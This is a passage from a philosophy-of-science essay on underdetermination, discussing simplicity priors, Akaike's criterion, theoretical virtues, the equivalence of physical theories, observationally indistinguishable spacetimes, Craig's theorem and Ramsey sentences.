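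The least controversial source of unequal priors is other evidence. An electrician who has opened a thousand boxes of the same make and found a plain switch in 990 of them can reasonably give a plain switch a prior of about 0.99 in the next box, even though its contents are hidden. We have no similar count for electrons, because nobody has looked inside wires and observed them. To favour electrons, we have to argue from other beliefs about unobservables, as Boyd did about forces, or find a general reason to give one kind of hypothesis a higher prior than another.

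Instrumentalists need such a reason too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points. To predict the next point, an instrumentalist has to prefer some of these curves to others, even though they all fit the existing points perfectly. This requires unequal priors, or something else that serves the same purpose, although the next point will at least test the preference.

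Scientists ignore most of the rival hypotheses that philosophers have invented. Laudan and Leplin suggested that these rivals lack some property that a genuine theory must have. Kukla argues that nobody can say what this property is, and that a Bayesian explanation is better: scientists ignore bizarre hypotheses because they consider them very improbable from the outset. This is plausible as a description of scientists, but it leaves open whether they are right to assign such low probabilities.

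### Priors from the length of a description

Simplicity is the general reason usually offered for favouring one hypothesis over another. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to quantify it. We choose a programming language and write each hypothesis as a program that computes its predictions. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program of *L* bits gets a prior of 2^(−*L*), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the priors add up to at most 1.

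If the switch theory takes 40 bits and the radio theory takes 50, the switch theory starts out 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. With no other candidates, we could be 99.9% confident before pressing the button that the box contains a switch.

However, the length of a program depends on the language. A language for radio engineers might have a very short command for an entire radio link and no command for a switch. If the radio theory took 30 bits in that language and the switch theory took 45, the radio theory would be 32,768 times as probable. A change of language can shift the lengths only so far, because we can run a program from one language in another by putting an interpreter in front of it, which adds a fixed number of bits. But that number can easily be in the thousands, so a change of language could reverse a difference of 10 bits between two theories.

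For prediction, the choice of language matters less. Suppose an unsuitable language gives a bad program a head start of 1,000 bits over a good one. If the good program gives each observation twice the probability that the bad one does, the head start is gone after 1,000 observations. If two programs always make the same predictions, no number of observations will change the head start.

Solomonoff wanted to predict observations, and his method doesn't require choosing between programs that make the same predictions. To forecast the next observation, we add up the weights of all the programs that fit the data so far, and programs that agree about the future add weight to the same forecast. An instrumentalist could use the whole method without believing what any of the programs implies about hidden structure.

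We could try to avoid the problem by choosing a language in which familiar physical processes have short names. That seems reasonable, but the priors would then rest on what we already believe about physics, and simplicity would only be a convenient summary of those beliefs.

Another argument for simplicity doesn't depend on any particular language. The probabilities of incompatible hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so fewer than a hundred of them can each have a prior above 1%. Since there are only finitely many descriptions of any given length, priors must shrink towards zero as descriptions get longer. But this constraint doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses should have the higher prior, because we could rank the first million however we liked and still satisfy it.

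### Simplicity as an aid to prediction

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a different use for simplicity in 1973. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, argues that Akaike's work supports a form of instrumentalism. Akaike's work concerns models, which are hypotheses with adjustable parameters. To predict with a model, we set its parameters to the values that make the existing data most probable, then use the fitted model to forecast new data from the same source. The model's predictive accuracy is how well it would do on average if we repeated both steps many times.

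In one of Sober's examples, a scientist samples two large populations of corn plants and finds average heights of 62 and 64 inches. In one model, the populations have the same average height, and the fitted version predicts 63 inches for both. In the other, the averages differ, and the fitted version predicts 62 and 64. Nobody believes that two large populations have exactly the same average, so we know in advance that the same-height model is false. It may still predict new samples better, because part of the gap between 62 and 64 may be due to which plants the scientist happened to pick.

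Akaike proved that, under certain assumptions, we can estimate a model's predictive accuracy without bias by calculating

log P(data | fitted model) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth having only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose we know that heights within each population have a standard deviation of 5 inches, and we measure *n* plants from each. The different-height model then beats the same-height model by *n*/25 on the first term and loses by 1 on the second. With 20 plants from each population, its gain is 0.8, so Akaike's criterion favours the model that we know to be false. With 100 plants its gain is 4, and the criterion favours the true one.

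The molecular clock hypothesis is that DNA has changed at the same rate in two lineages since their common ancestor. Biologists test it against a model that allows the rates to be equal or unequal, and so cannot be false. The clock is a special case of that model, so no Bayesian could consider it more probable. Yet biologists still collect data to test the clock, and sometimes decline to reject it. Sober argues that this is baffling if they want to know which model is true, but sensible if they want accurate predictions.

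Ernest Nagel claimed that the dispute between realists and instrumentalists was merely verbal, because seeking truth and seeking accurate predictions would lead scientists to the same theories. Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, replies with an analogy. One of ten low-numbered buses stops at Fred's door, but nobody knows which, and the other nine go far in the wrong direction. All the high-numbered buses stop near his house. Someone who wants to get as close as possible should take a high-numbered bus, even though none goes to the door. Similarly, a scientist may predict better by not aiming at the exact truth, even if the exact truth would predict best.

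Sober still gives truth a role. His slogan is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models", because a fitted model with a better score is, by Akaike's estimate, closer to the truth. Closeness here is measured by Kullback-Leibler distance, which is how far one set of probabilities for the data departs from another. Fatollahi, in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, argues that closeness in this sense could explain why science succeeds, but concedes that it probably falls short of what realists want. It does fall short for the present problem, because two theories that give all possible data the same probabilities are equally close to the truth by this measure, even if only one of them is right about the mechanism.

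Other philosophers have tried to reduce the disagreement between realists and instrumentalists. *Realism versus Instrumentalism in a New Statistical Framework* uses computer simulations to argue that predictive success depends on closeness to the truth, even in the kind of case instrumentalists have relied on. *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism* (2024) points out that an instrumentalist who asks which model predicts best wants the true answer.

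None of this helps to choose between theories that make the same predictions. Sober's instrumentalist would see nothing to choose between them, because on this view simplicity matters only as a means to accurate prediction. If we add a velocity for the whole universe to Newton's mechanics, we have good reason to drop this extra parameter, but Akaike's criterion doesn't supply that reason. The criterion penalizes extra parameters because fitting them to noisy data makes predictions worse, and changing the universe's velocity doesn't change any prediction. Akaike's proof also assumes that repeated estimates of each parameter would follow a bell curve, and the data give no estimate of this velocity.

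### Simplicity and changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that investigators who prefer the simplest theory compatible with their evidence will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. He does not claim that simple theories are more probable.

Suppose two physicists want to know how many kinds of particle there are. They know that the number is finite and that each kind will eventually show up in their detector, but this may take any length of time. Three kinds have appeared so far. The cautious physicist says there are three, and will say four only if a fourth appears. The bold physicist already says four. If no fourth kind appears, the bold physicist must eventually switch to three or risk being wrong forever. A fourth kind may then appear the next day, forcing a second change of mind, back to four, where the cautious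 physicist needed only one. The bold physicist could wait longer before switching to three, but the fourth kind could always take even longer to appear.

This argument supports a policy, but it gives no reason to think that there are probably only three kinds of particle. If the fourth kind appears soon, the bold physicist will not have to change their mind. The argument also assumes that observation will eventually correct a mistaken theory. When two theories agree about every possible observation, someone can adopt the more complicated one and never have to give it up. No policy is then sure to reach the truth, so the argument that simplicity gets us there faster does not apply.

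### Whether unobservables are a special case

In *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason*, Earman (1993) based his special worry about unobservables on a distinction between two ways evidence can fail to separate hypotheses. In the milder case, the hypotheses have the same observable consequences. In the more serious case, two possible worlds produce all the same observations, although a different hypothesis is true in each. No method of inquiry could then be guaranteed to find the truth, because it would receive the same evidence in both worlds and so give the same answer.

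Earman argued that hypotheses about observable things can have the milder problem without the more serious one. In a version of his example, there is an endless row of locks and an endless supply of keys. One hypothesis is that every lock has a key that opens it, and the other is that some lock has no key. The evidence consists of the results of trying particular keys in particular locks. Any finite set of results is compatible with both hypotheses, but a complete record of every key in every lock would settle which is true. Earman then proved that, if the evidence can include a wide enough range of statements, hypotheses that go beyond the vocabulary of the evidence have the more serious problem whenever they have the same observable consequences.

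Douven and Horsten (1998) objected in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* that this comparison was unfair, because Earman allowed many more kinds of evidence in the theorem than in the example. In the example, someone can report that key 7 opens lock 3 but not that some key opens some lock, even though anyone who has observed the first has also observed the second. If we allow both reports, the two hypotheses no longer have the same observable consequences, because "every lock has a key" implies that some key opens some lock, while "some lock has no key" does not.

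Douven and Horsten repaired the argument by applying the same minimum standard of evidence to both kinds of hypothesis. They proved that, under this standard, no pair of finitely stated hypotheses about observables could serve the same purpose as Earman's example, but that larger sets could. They concluded that the difference between observables and unobservables is real, and that their results strengthen Earman's case for it.

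The result applies only to hypotheses with the same observable consequences, and it does not show how common such hypotheses are. It also concerns whether a method is *sure* to find the truth, so a realist who gives one hypothesis a prior 1,000 times as high as its rival's can accept the result and still be confident in that hypothesis. The dispute is then about whether that prior is reasonable.

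### Theoretical virtues in real disputes

Scientists choose between large theories by appealing to what philosophers call theoretical virtues, which include simplicity, scope, explanatory power, success with new predictions and agreement with other theories. They rarely count bits or adjustable parameters. Inference to the best explanation, which means believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence, depends on treating some of these virtues as signs of truth. Alai (2019), in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism*, argues that the virtues let us choose between empirically equivalent theories, and that this is why underdetermination did not seriously trouble scientists before the twentieth century. Van Fraassen, who thinks we should believe less, rejects this use of the virtues.

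Tulodziecki objects that serious contenders all tend to have the virtues. This would be true even if the virtues were signs of truth, because scientists would hardly have taken seriously a theory that lacked them.

Her main example is the nineteenth-century debate about cholera. On the miasma theory, people caught the disease mainly from air contaminated by rotting matter. The London doctor John Snow thought that they caught it by swallowing something from the bowels of other victims, usually in drinking water. Snow could explain why miners, who worked far from any source of miasma, had so much cholera. They ate underground with dirty hands and had no privies. In a part of South London, two water companies supplied some 300,000 people who were otherwise much alike. Snow predicted that customers of the company that drew its water from a filthier stretch of the Thames would die of cholera more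 often, and they did.

However, the miasma theory could explain why cholera was worse in hot weather and in marshy or crowded places, and why quarantines failed to stop it. It also led to successful predictions. William Farr, the statistician in charge of England's death records, found a formula for how cholera deaths fell with elevation, which was more precise than anything Snow had, and later confirmed it. When the American epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir plotted Farr's results in 1961, he thought they would impress any scientist at any time. The theory was nonetheless false, and Farr's formula eventually failed.

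The best-qualified people of the time disagreed about which theory explained more, partly because they wanted to explain different things. Tulodziecki finds the same pattern in the debate about continental drift. Supporters of drift valued its scope, since it connected fossils, rocks and ancient climates across the planet. Many specialists cared more about detailed answers to problems in their own fields, where they found the theory weak. Both sides valued agreement with other theories, but drift agreed better with the study of magnetism in rocks, and the view that continents stay put agreed better with several established theories in geology. No common scale exists for weighing scope, detail and agreement with different theories against each other.

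Tulodziecki's own view is that a virtue counts in a theory's favour when it helps scientists towards a goal they actually have, such as understanding something, unifying two fields or solving a particular puzzle. Truth is only one of these goals. The claim that fairies cause the tides is simple in a way, and we could give it as much scope as we like by making the fairies responsible for the weather too, but neither virtue helps anyone predict tides along a complicated coastline. Whether the virtues can break a tie between theories therefore depends on the case, and sometimes they can't.

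This is a good account of why scientists value the virtues, but it is less helpful about what to believe, because a false theory can also serve many of these goals. The virtues can still be evidence of truth even if some false theories have impressive virtues. Suppose nine in ten true theories in some field explain a wide range of facts, and so do six in ten false ones. Learning that a theory does so should then multiply the odds that it is true by 1.5. But if two rivals both do so, their relative probability stays the same. So Tulodziecki is right that the virtues will often fail to decide between serious rivals, whether or not they are signs of truth.

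Norton (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, is more optimistic that ties will end. He argues that a theory with slightly better evidence tends to extend its lead, because scientists can use what they have established to draw further conclusions. In the 1890s, J. J. Thomson thought that cathode rays, the beams inside an evacuated glass tube with a high voltage across it, were streams of charged particles, while Philipp Lenard thought they were waves in the ether. Thomson showed that magnetic fields bend the rays just as they would bend charged particles, which Lenard struggled to explain. A metal vessel placed in the path of the rays also became negatively charged. Supporters of the wave theory could have called this charge an accident of the apparatus, but that explanation was much less plausible once the particle theory had other evidence.

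The cholera dispute ended in a similar way. Farr himself helped to collect the data from the London epidemic of 1866 that supported Snow. We can check whether simpler or more explanatory theories tend to be true only in disputes like these, which observation eventually settles. If two theories agree about every possible observation, nobody will ever find out which is right. A realist who relies on simplicity and explanatory power to choose between them has to assume that these are as reliable in this case as in the cases we can check.

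## Whether theories with the same predictions are different theories

Two theories that agree about every possible observation may be the same theory in different words, in which case nobody has to choose between them. The simplest case is Quine's example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. A textbook that made the swap would contain the sentence "atoms contain molecules", but readers who knew how it used the words would have no reason to dispute it.

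### Translating one theory into another

Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) turned this into a general test. Two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and reinterpreting the predicates of one can make it logically equivalent to the other. Predicates are expressions like "is an electron" or "is heavier than". To reinterpret a predicate, we replace it everywhere with another expression that applies to the same number of things at a time.

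Quine thought that a version of Poincaré's two worlds, one infinite and one finite with shrinking objects, would pass this test. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, objects that the finite world has a centre and the infinite one doesn't. No expression in the infinite-space theory picks out a single special point, so it cannot translate "is the centre", and the two are different theories by Quine's own test.

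The answer affects which replies a realist can use. Boyd argued that a geometry with a universal force has less support than its equivalent without one, which makes sense only if the two are different theories. A realist can say that the evidence favours one member of such a pair or that the pair is a single theory, but not both.

Logicians have a more exact version of Quine's idea, called definitional equivalence, which Clark Glymour brought into the philosophy of science in the 1970s. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define all the other's terms, and the theories become logically equivalent once we add the definitions. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give the example of putting things in order. One theory uses the symbol < and the other uses ≤. Each symbol is definable from the other:

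- x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y.
- x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y.

We can state the same things with either symbol, and nobody would look for evidence about which one describes the world.

Physicists rarely write their theories in formal logic, so Glymour adapted the idea to a theory's models. A model here is a complete description of one way things could be if the theory were true. Glymour required that each model of one theory convert into exactly one model of the other, with the same observations, and that this second model convert back into the first.

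Glymour's test can be too strict. Suppose one electrician describes the circuit in the box with the button by giving a voltage for every point, with one battery terminal at 0 volts and the other at 9. Another gives only the differences between points, such as 9 volts between the terminals. Adding 100 volts to every point changes the first description but not the reading on any meter connected across the circuit. Each description by differences therefore matches infinitely many descriptions by voltages, so the two ways of describing the circuit fail the test. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, makes the same point about electromagnetism as a whole. Physicists describe it interchangeably with fields or with quantities called potentials, although many different potentials correspond to the same field.

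Hans Halvorson and Weatherall proposed a looser criterion from category theory, a branch of mathematics. They represent a theory as a network of models connected by arrows, where each arrow is a way of turning one model into another that preserves whatever matters physically. Two theories are equivalent if we can map one network onto the other in a way that meets three conditions. The arrows between any two models must correspond one-to-one with the arrows between their counterparts. The map must reach every model of the other theory, or at least one interchangeable with it. Corresponding models must also agree about what people would observe. The electricians' theories meet this criterion only if we include arrows between voltage descriptions that differ only by a constant.

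So the criterion works only after somebody has decided which differences between models are physically real, which is most of what we wanted to know. Weatherall himself later argued, in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), that the arrows alone probably don't capture a theory's structure. Barrett and Halvorson think definitional equivalence is too strict and the categorical criterion too generous.

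A match in mathematical form is not enough to make two theories the same. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, points out that the same mathematics describes the jiggling of a pollen grain in water and the movement of share prices. We can translate "position" as "price" throughout, but the two theories are still about different things. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) makes a similar point about pairs of theories in modern physics, some of which are logically equivalent as mathematics but disagree about the world once physicists interpret them.

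### Norton's argument from short proofs

The rivals premise gets much of its support from examples of equivalent theories in physics. Norton argues that these examples defeat their own purpose, because the easier it is to prove that two theories are equivalent, the more likely it is that they are the same theory. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A theory has endlessly many observable consequences. To prove that two theories share them all, we need a manageable description of what each theory predicts.
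2. That description will almost certainly use the theory's own central terms. If we could describe everything observable just as compactly without mentioning electrons, the electrons would be doing no work and we should drop them.
3. A short proof therefore has to connect the central terms of one theory with those of the other. It is unlikely to succeed unless the theories have very similar structures.
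4. If each structure converts into the other without loss, the theories are probably two forms of one theory.
5. If something is lost, one theory has a part that the other lacks. But the other theory has the same observable consequences without that part, so it probably represents nothing real.

Norton concludes that theories whose equivalence we can prove in a journal article are "very strong candidates for being variant formulations of the same theory". He does not claim that they must be. If they are logically distinct, anyone can insist that the difference between them is real.

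Step 5 needs an exception. Kukla's simplest rival makes the same predictions as a theory of electrons but contains no electrons, so step 5 seems to imply that electrons represent nothing real. Norton replies that the rival still depends on electrons, because we have to use the original theory to work out what the rival predicts. The geology that begins in 4004 BC depends on ordinary geology in the same way. Norton calls removing structure that the predictions depend on "gratuitous impoverishment". So a part of a theory is superfluous only if we can derive the predictions without it.

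Apparent proofs of equivalence can also be wrong. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger and Carl Eckart published what physicists took to be proofs that two early forms of quantum mechanics, Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, were the same theory. Magnus describes F. A. Muller's later finding that in 1926 the two theories didn't even make the same predictions. At the time, Schrödinger thought of an electron as a spread-out lump of charged matter, which implied that a small detector should catch only part of its charge. Matrix mechanics didn't imply this. Later versions of the two theories turned out to be forms of a single theory, partly because physicists developed them on the assumption that they were.

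### How much the argument establishes

In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) accept that it is sometimes right to treat apparent rivals as one theory. Their main example is the opening of Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. According to the electrical theory of the time, a magnet moving towards a wire at rest creates an electric field that drives a current through the wire. If the wire moves towards a magnet at rest, there is no electric field near the magnet, and a different kind of force produces the current. The current is the same in both cases. Einstein concluded that the two descriptions were of the same situation, rather than that one was true and nobody would ever know which.

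To say this, Einstein had to give up absolute motion. Taken literally, the two descriptions contradict each other, because they disagree about which object is truly moving and which is truly at rest. Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, apart from trivial cases like translating a textbook from French into German, we can treat two theories as one only if we stop believing in something that at least one of them seems to describe. A proof of equivalence cannot justify that by itself, since we also need a reason to think that the thing doesn't exist.

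One example of an idle addition is an undetectable dragon in a garage. Adding the dragon to particle physics changes no predictions, but the enlarged theory makes a further claim about what exists. We dismiss that claim because the rest of science gives us no reason to believe in dragons. If somebody built a dragon detector and it went off, we would have been wrong.

They offer two considerations, rather than a rule, for deciding when to treat a difference as unreal. The first is whether future instruments might detect it. Before the first neutrino detectors, it would have been rash to call neutrinos superfluous, since physicists could reasonably expect better technology to find them. But better microscopes would make it no easier to detect absolute velocity. The second is whether the disputed part helps scientists develop the theory. Both considerations depend on what people know at the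 time. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists could reasonably hope to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, so they had good reason to believe that it existed.

This seems right, and it makes the response less special than it first appears. In the interesting cases, we are judging that something doesn't exist because we can explain everything without it, rather than discovering that two sentences mean the same thing. That judgment appeals to simplicity, so an instrumentalist who rejects such appeals elsewhere can reject this one too.

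### Lorentz's ether and Einstein's relativity

Lorentz thought that light was a wave in the ether. He also thought that a body moving through the ether at speed *v* shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light, and that a moving clock slows down by the same factor.

Suppose a red spaceship and a blue one pass each other at 60% of the speed of light. On Lorentz's theory, if the red ship is at rest in the ether, the blue ship's rulers really have shrunk to 80% of their proper length and its clocks really are running at 80% of their proper rate. Yet the blue crew will find that the *red* ship's rulers are short and its clocks slow, by the same factor. Lorentz would explain that the blue crew are using shrunken rulers and slow clocks, and have synchronised the clocks wrongly because they don't realise they are moving. If the blue ship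 is the one at rest, both crews get exactly the same readings as before, but the red crew are mistaken. Einstein's theory also predicts these readings, but on his theory neither ship is truly at rest and neither crew is mistaken.

Norton explains that Lorentz's theory becomes Einstein's if we accept measurements made with moving rulers and clocks as correct and discard the ether's state of rest. Since no observation could reveal which steady motion counts as rest, physicists usually regard the state of rest as a fiction rather than a fact we can never know. They treat the absolute velocity of a Newtonian universe the same way.

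Norton says that most physicists came to regard Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as variants of one theory. It might be more accurate to say that physicists corrected Lorentz's theory and that the corrected version is Einstein's. Lorentz went on believing in a true state of rest long after 1905. He understood what those words meant, but he believed in something that most physicists think does not exist. Those physicists could still turn out to be wrong, since, as Frost-Arnold and Magnus note, Bohm's theory of quantum mechanics requires absolute velocities.

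### Newtonian gravity as a force and as curvature

The two forms of Newtonian gravity are harder to compare. In the usual form, spacetime is flat, and matter of density ρ produces a gravitational potential φ. If we choose units that make Newton's constant equal to 1, the equations are:

∇²φ = 4πρ  and  acceleration = −∇φ

The first equation relates the potential to the matter, and the second implies that bodies accelerate in the direction where the potential falls most steeply. In Cartan and Friedrichs's form, matter curves spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. This form has no potential or gravitational force.

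Weatherall uses two theorems that Andrzej Trautman published in 1965. Every model of the force theory converts into exactly one model of the curvature theory with the same matter and motions, but every suitable model of the curvature theory converts into many different models of the force theory.

The force theory of gravity has many models where the curvature theory has one, because the force theory divides each fall into two parts: how the body would move without gravity, and how far gravity pulls it off that course. Suppose we add an extra pull to the left, of the same strength everywhere in the universe, and change the standard of unforced motion so that a body with no forces on it accelerates to the right at the same rate. The two changes cancel out, and everything moves as before. The curvature theory describes only the combined result, so it has a single model for both cases.

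Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent. He also argued that the evidence supports the curvature theory better, because the force theory makes extra, unsupported claims about a potential. Weatherall replied that whether the theories are equivalent depends on how we understand the force theory. If an extra uniform pull would be a real physical difference, as physicists traditionally assumed, Glymour is right. If it only changes the description, like adding 100 volts to every point in a circuit, the theories are equivalent by the categorical criterion.

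Weatherall leans towards the second reading, partly because the traditional one leads to contradictions in an infinite universe filled evenly with matter. The equations then allow a gravitational field that pulls everything towards any centre we choose, even though no point there differs from any other.

If Weatherall is right, we can describe this kind of universe equally correctly with or without curved spacetime. That would be striking, because whether spacetime is curved seems like a question on which a realist should expect one answer. But he adds that, on the second reading, the force theory no longer has a fixed standard of unaccelerated motion, so it doesn't really imply that spacetime is flat. The theories agree about curvature because we have removed the claim on which they disagreed. Someone who believes in a real gravitational force, with a definite strength at each point, still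 holds a different theory.

### Universes that no observer could tell apart

At any moment, an observer can have received signals only from a limited region of spacetime, because nothing travels faster than light. In 1977 Glymour and David Malament used this to describe universes with different overall shapes that no observer could distinguish. On Malament's definition, universe A is observationally indistinguishable from universe B if every place and time in A has a counterpart in B with an exactly similar past. An observer in A could then never rule out living in B.

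Suppose that space in universe A is a closed loop, and that it expands so fast that an observer never receives light from the same place in both directions. In universe B the loop is twice as long, and everything that happens also happens on the opposite side. Nobody in B will ever see both copies of a galaxy, so observers in the two universes will see the same things however long they look. Malament's own examples also rely on limits to how far observers can see in an expanding universe, according to *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021).

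Manchak (2008), in *Can We Know the Global Structure of Spacetime?*, proved that such pairs are typical in general relativity. Every spacetime has an indistinguishable counterpart with a different overall structure, unless it contains an event with the whole of spacetime in its past. Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, outlines the proof. We choose a series of observers whose pasts together cover all of universe A. Then we line up an endless row of copies of A and reserve one observer's past in each copy. Outside the reserved past, we cut slits in each copy and glue their edges to slits in extra copies of A, which act as bridges to the next copy in the row. The result is a single connected universe that contains every reserved past intact, so whatever an observer in A can see, some observer in the new universe can see too. Because the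 bridges lie outside the reserved pasts, we can alter them without changing what those observers see.

Linford uses this freedom to ask whether we could know that all of spacetime had a beginning. He starts with an expanding universe full of thinly spread matter, in which every path into the past ends at a Big Bang. He then replaces one of the bridges with a region where a cloud of matter erupts from a white hole, which is a black hole run backwards in time. Some paths in that region go back for ever. The new universe satisfies Einstein's equations, and its matter meets physicists' standard conditions on energy.

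These are two different universes, not two descriptions of one, because everything has a finite past in only one of them. Unlike the ether's state of rest, the extra regions are places containing matter, and anyone living there would have no doubt that their surroundings were real. General relativity allows both universes, so they don't belong to different theories. But finding out which one we live in poses the same difficulty as choosing between equivalent theories.

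Norton was unsure what to make of such cases in 2003. He called them highly contrived, and pointed out that all observers' data combined would settle the shape of spacetime, although nobody could ever collect it in one place. He also noted that cosmologists routinely draw conclusions about regions from which no signal has reached us. By 2011 he was more pessimistic. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) reports that Norton could find no justification for the inductive inferences that lead us to prefer reasonable spacetimes to their artificial counterparts. One possible justification is the cosmological principle, that the universe is much the same everywhere, but we would have to assume that it holds in regions we cannot see.

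Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, object that Manchak's counterparts are not physically reasonable, even though they match reasonable spacetimes in every small region. They propose a further condition that reasonable spacetimes should meet and Manchak's counterparts don't. Linford agrees that these stitched-together universes are implausible, but replies that they serve only to prove that counterparts exist, and that there are many other ways to construct one. Even if each counterpart is very improbable, it may not be improbable that one of them is real. He also doubts that induction from known laws will help much, because most laws concern what happens locally, and counterparts can obey the same local laws.

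The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the counterparts are probable taken together. That depends on prior probabilities, and nobody has a well-founded way to assign these to whole universes.

### What the response gains for realism, and its possible cost

Realists gain a good deal if they use the response selectively. Theories that disagree about the ether's state of rest, or about a uniform gravitational pull, are among the best examples of equivalent theories in the history of physics. In both cases we can identify the disputed part and see that the predictions don't depend on it, so a realist can drop that part and believe the rest. Structural realists, who believe only in the structure a theory describes, face the question of how much would be left if we did this everywhere.

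Realists run into trouble if they say that theories with the same predictions are always the same theory. Weatherall's 2018 review lists several philosophers who held this view, including Reichenbach. It makes underdetermination impossible by definition. But it also makes "there are electrons" the same theory as "there are no electrons, but everything looks as if there were", so someone who believed in electrons would believe nothing that an instrumentalist doesn't. This is close to the logical empiricists' view that claims about electrons are really claims about instrument needles and streaks in cloud chambers. And if no observer could find out whether the whole of spacetime had a beginning, there would be no fact about whether it did.

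A realist therefore needs a reason besides undetectability to call a difference unreal. For the ether, the reason is that any steady motion could equally well be chosen as the state of rest without changing any prediction. No similar reason applies to distant regions of spacetime. If no observation could reveal whether they exist, it is better to admit that we don't know than to deny that there is a fact about it.

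## What remains of a theory when its unobservables are set aside

An instrumentalist who wants to keep a theory's predictions without believing in its unobservables can try to rewrite the theory in purely observational words. They can also replace words like "electron" with a bare "something", or leave the theory as it is and believe only part of what it implies.

### Craig's theorem

Some theoretical terms are easy to do without. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks uses only observational words, but it has exceptions, since some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) explains how to improve the rule using specific gravity, which is a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This law gets the hollow ball right and applies to every solid and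 liquid. We could avoid the term "specific gravity" by writing "weight divided by volume" each time.

Nobody has managed to define electrons away like this, but Hempel described an argument that they too are unnecessary. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes it in full. A theoretical term is meant to get us from some observations to others. If it succeeds, there should be a law that connects those observations directly, and we could use that law instead. If it fails, we have no use for it.

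The argument assumes that observational laws can always replace laws about unobservables. In 1953 the American logician William Craig proved a theorem that seems to guarantee this. If a computer program can list a theory's consequences, there is another theory with exactly the same observational consequences whose axioms use only observational words.

The first step is to have the program derive the theory's consequences one after another and keep those that contain only observational words. The result is an endless list, but we can't simply call everything on it an axiom, because there has to be a procedure for deciding whether any given sentence is an axiom. If a sentence is not among the first million entries, it might be the next one, or it might never appear. Craig's solution, which Ketland sets out in *Craig's Theorem*, is to repeat the *n*th sentence *n* times:

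1. The first sentence, A, stays as it is.
2. The second sentence, B, becomes "B and B".
3. The third sentence, C, becomes "C and C and C", and so on.

"C and C and C" is true in exactly the same circumstances as C, so the repetition doesn't change what follows from the list. The number of repetitions gives the position in the list to check. To find out whether "C and C and C" is an axiom, we run the program until it has produced three entries and check whether the third is C. If we can divide a sentence into repetitions in more than one way, we check each division.

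The new theory is impractical to use because it has infinitely many axioms, and we need the original theory to find out what they are. Hempel himself thought the axioms would be unmanageable. The philosopher Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery" and complained that it doesn't explain phenomena in terms of a few basic principles. Hilary Putnam objected that the dilemma depends on treating successful prediction as the only aim of science.

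Instrumentalists could reply to Field and Putnam that they care only about prediction, but Hempel had another objection, which concerns prediction itself. Scientists often predict by induction, and removing theoretical terms may change which observations support which predictions. In Craig's version of continental drift, for example, claims about the magnetism of old rocks and claims about ancient climates are separate items on a list, with no theory to connect them. Someone who believed only the list and had never heard of drift would have little reason to expect unusual fossils where they had found unusual magnetism.

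Craig's procedure also selects sentences by their vocabulary, but an instrumentalist needs to select them by whether the things they describe are observable. "Red" is an observational word if anything is, but as Putnam pointed out, people also apply it to blood cells, which are too small to see. The procedure would therefore keep the sentence "some red things are too small to see", even though it is about unobservables. Van Fraassen concluded that the procedure yields "a hobbled and hamstrung version" of the theory's description of everything, rather than a description of the observable part of the world.

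Some philosophers have offered Craig's version of a theory as an empirically equivalent rival to the original. Kyle Stanford replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Craig's version is not a rival account of what lies behind the observations. Accepting it amounts to believing the theory's predictions and nothing else, which we already knew people could do.

### Ramsey sentences and structural realism

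The British philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a neater method in 1929. We replace each theoretical term with a variable, and put "there is something such that" in front. If Θ(O, T) is a theory with observational terms O and theoretical terms T, its Ramsey sentence is:

∃X Θ(O, X)

Suppose a lamp flashes three times, and our theory is that a different particle caused each flash. If we treat both "particle" and "caused" as theoretical terms, the theory's Ramsey sentence is "Some relation pairs each flash with a different unobservable thing." It does not specify what the things are or what the relation is.

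The Ramsey sentence has all the observational consequences of the original theory. Unlike Craig's version, it is a single sentence if the original theory has finitely many axioms, and we can derive predictions from it in the same way as from the original theory.

In 1989 John Worrall proposed structural realism, a position between realism and instrumentalism. In his view, we can sometimes believe that a theory is right about the structure of the unobservable world, even if we doubt what it implies about the nature of the things in that world. One attraction is that structure can survive when scientists replace one theory with a very different one. For example, physicists have given up the ether that Augustin Fresnel used to explain light, but they still use his equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall and Elie Zahar later proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence captures its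 structural content.

This would also help with underdetermination, which requires incompatible rival theories. Ketland reports in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* that Jane English showed in 1973 that two Ramsey sentences cannot contradict each other if both are empirically adequate. A structural realist could therefore believe both. But it is suspicious that theories that share only their predictions become compatible so easily. It suggests that their Ramsey sentences imply very little about unobservables.

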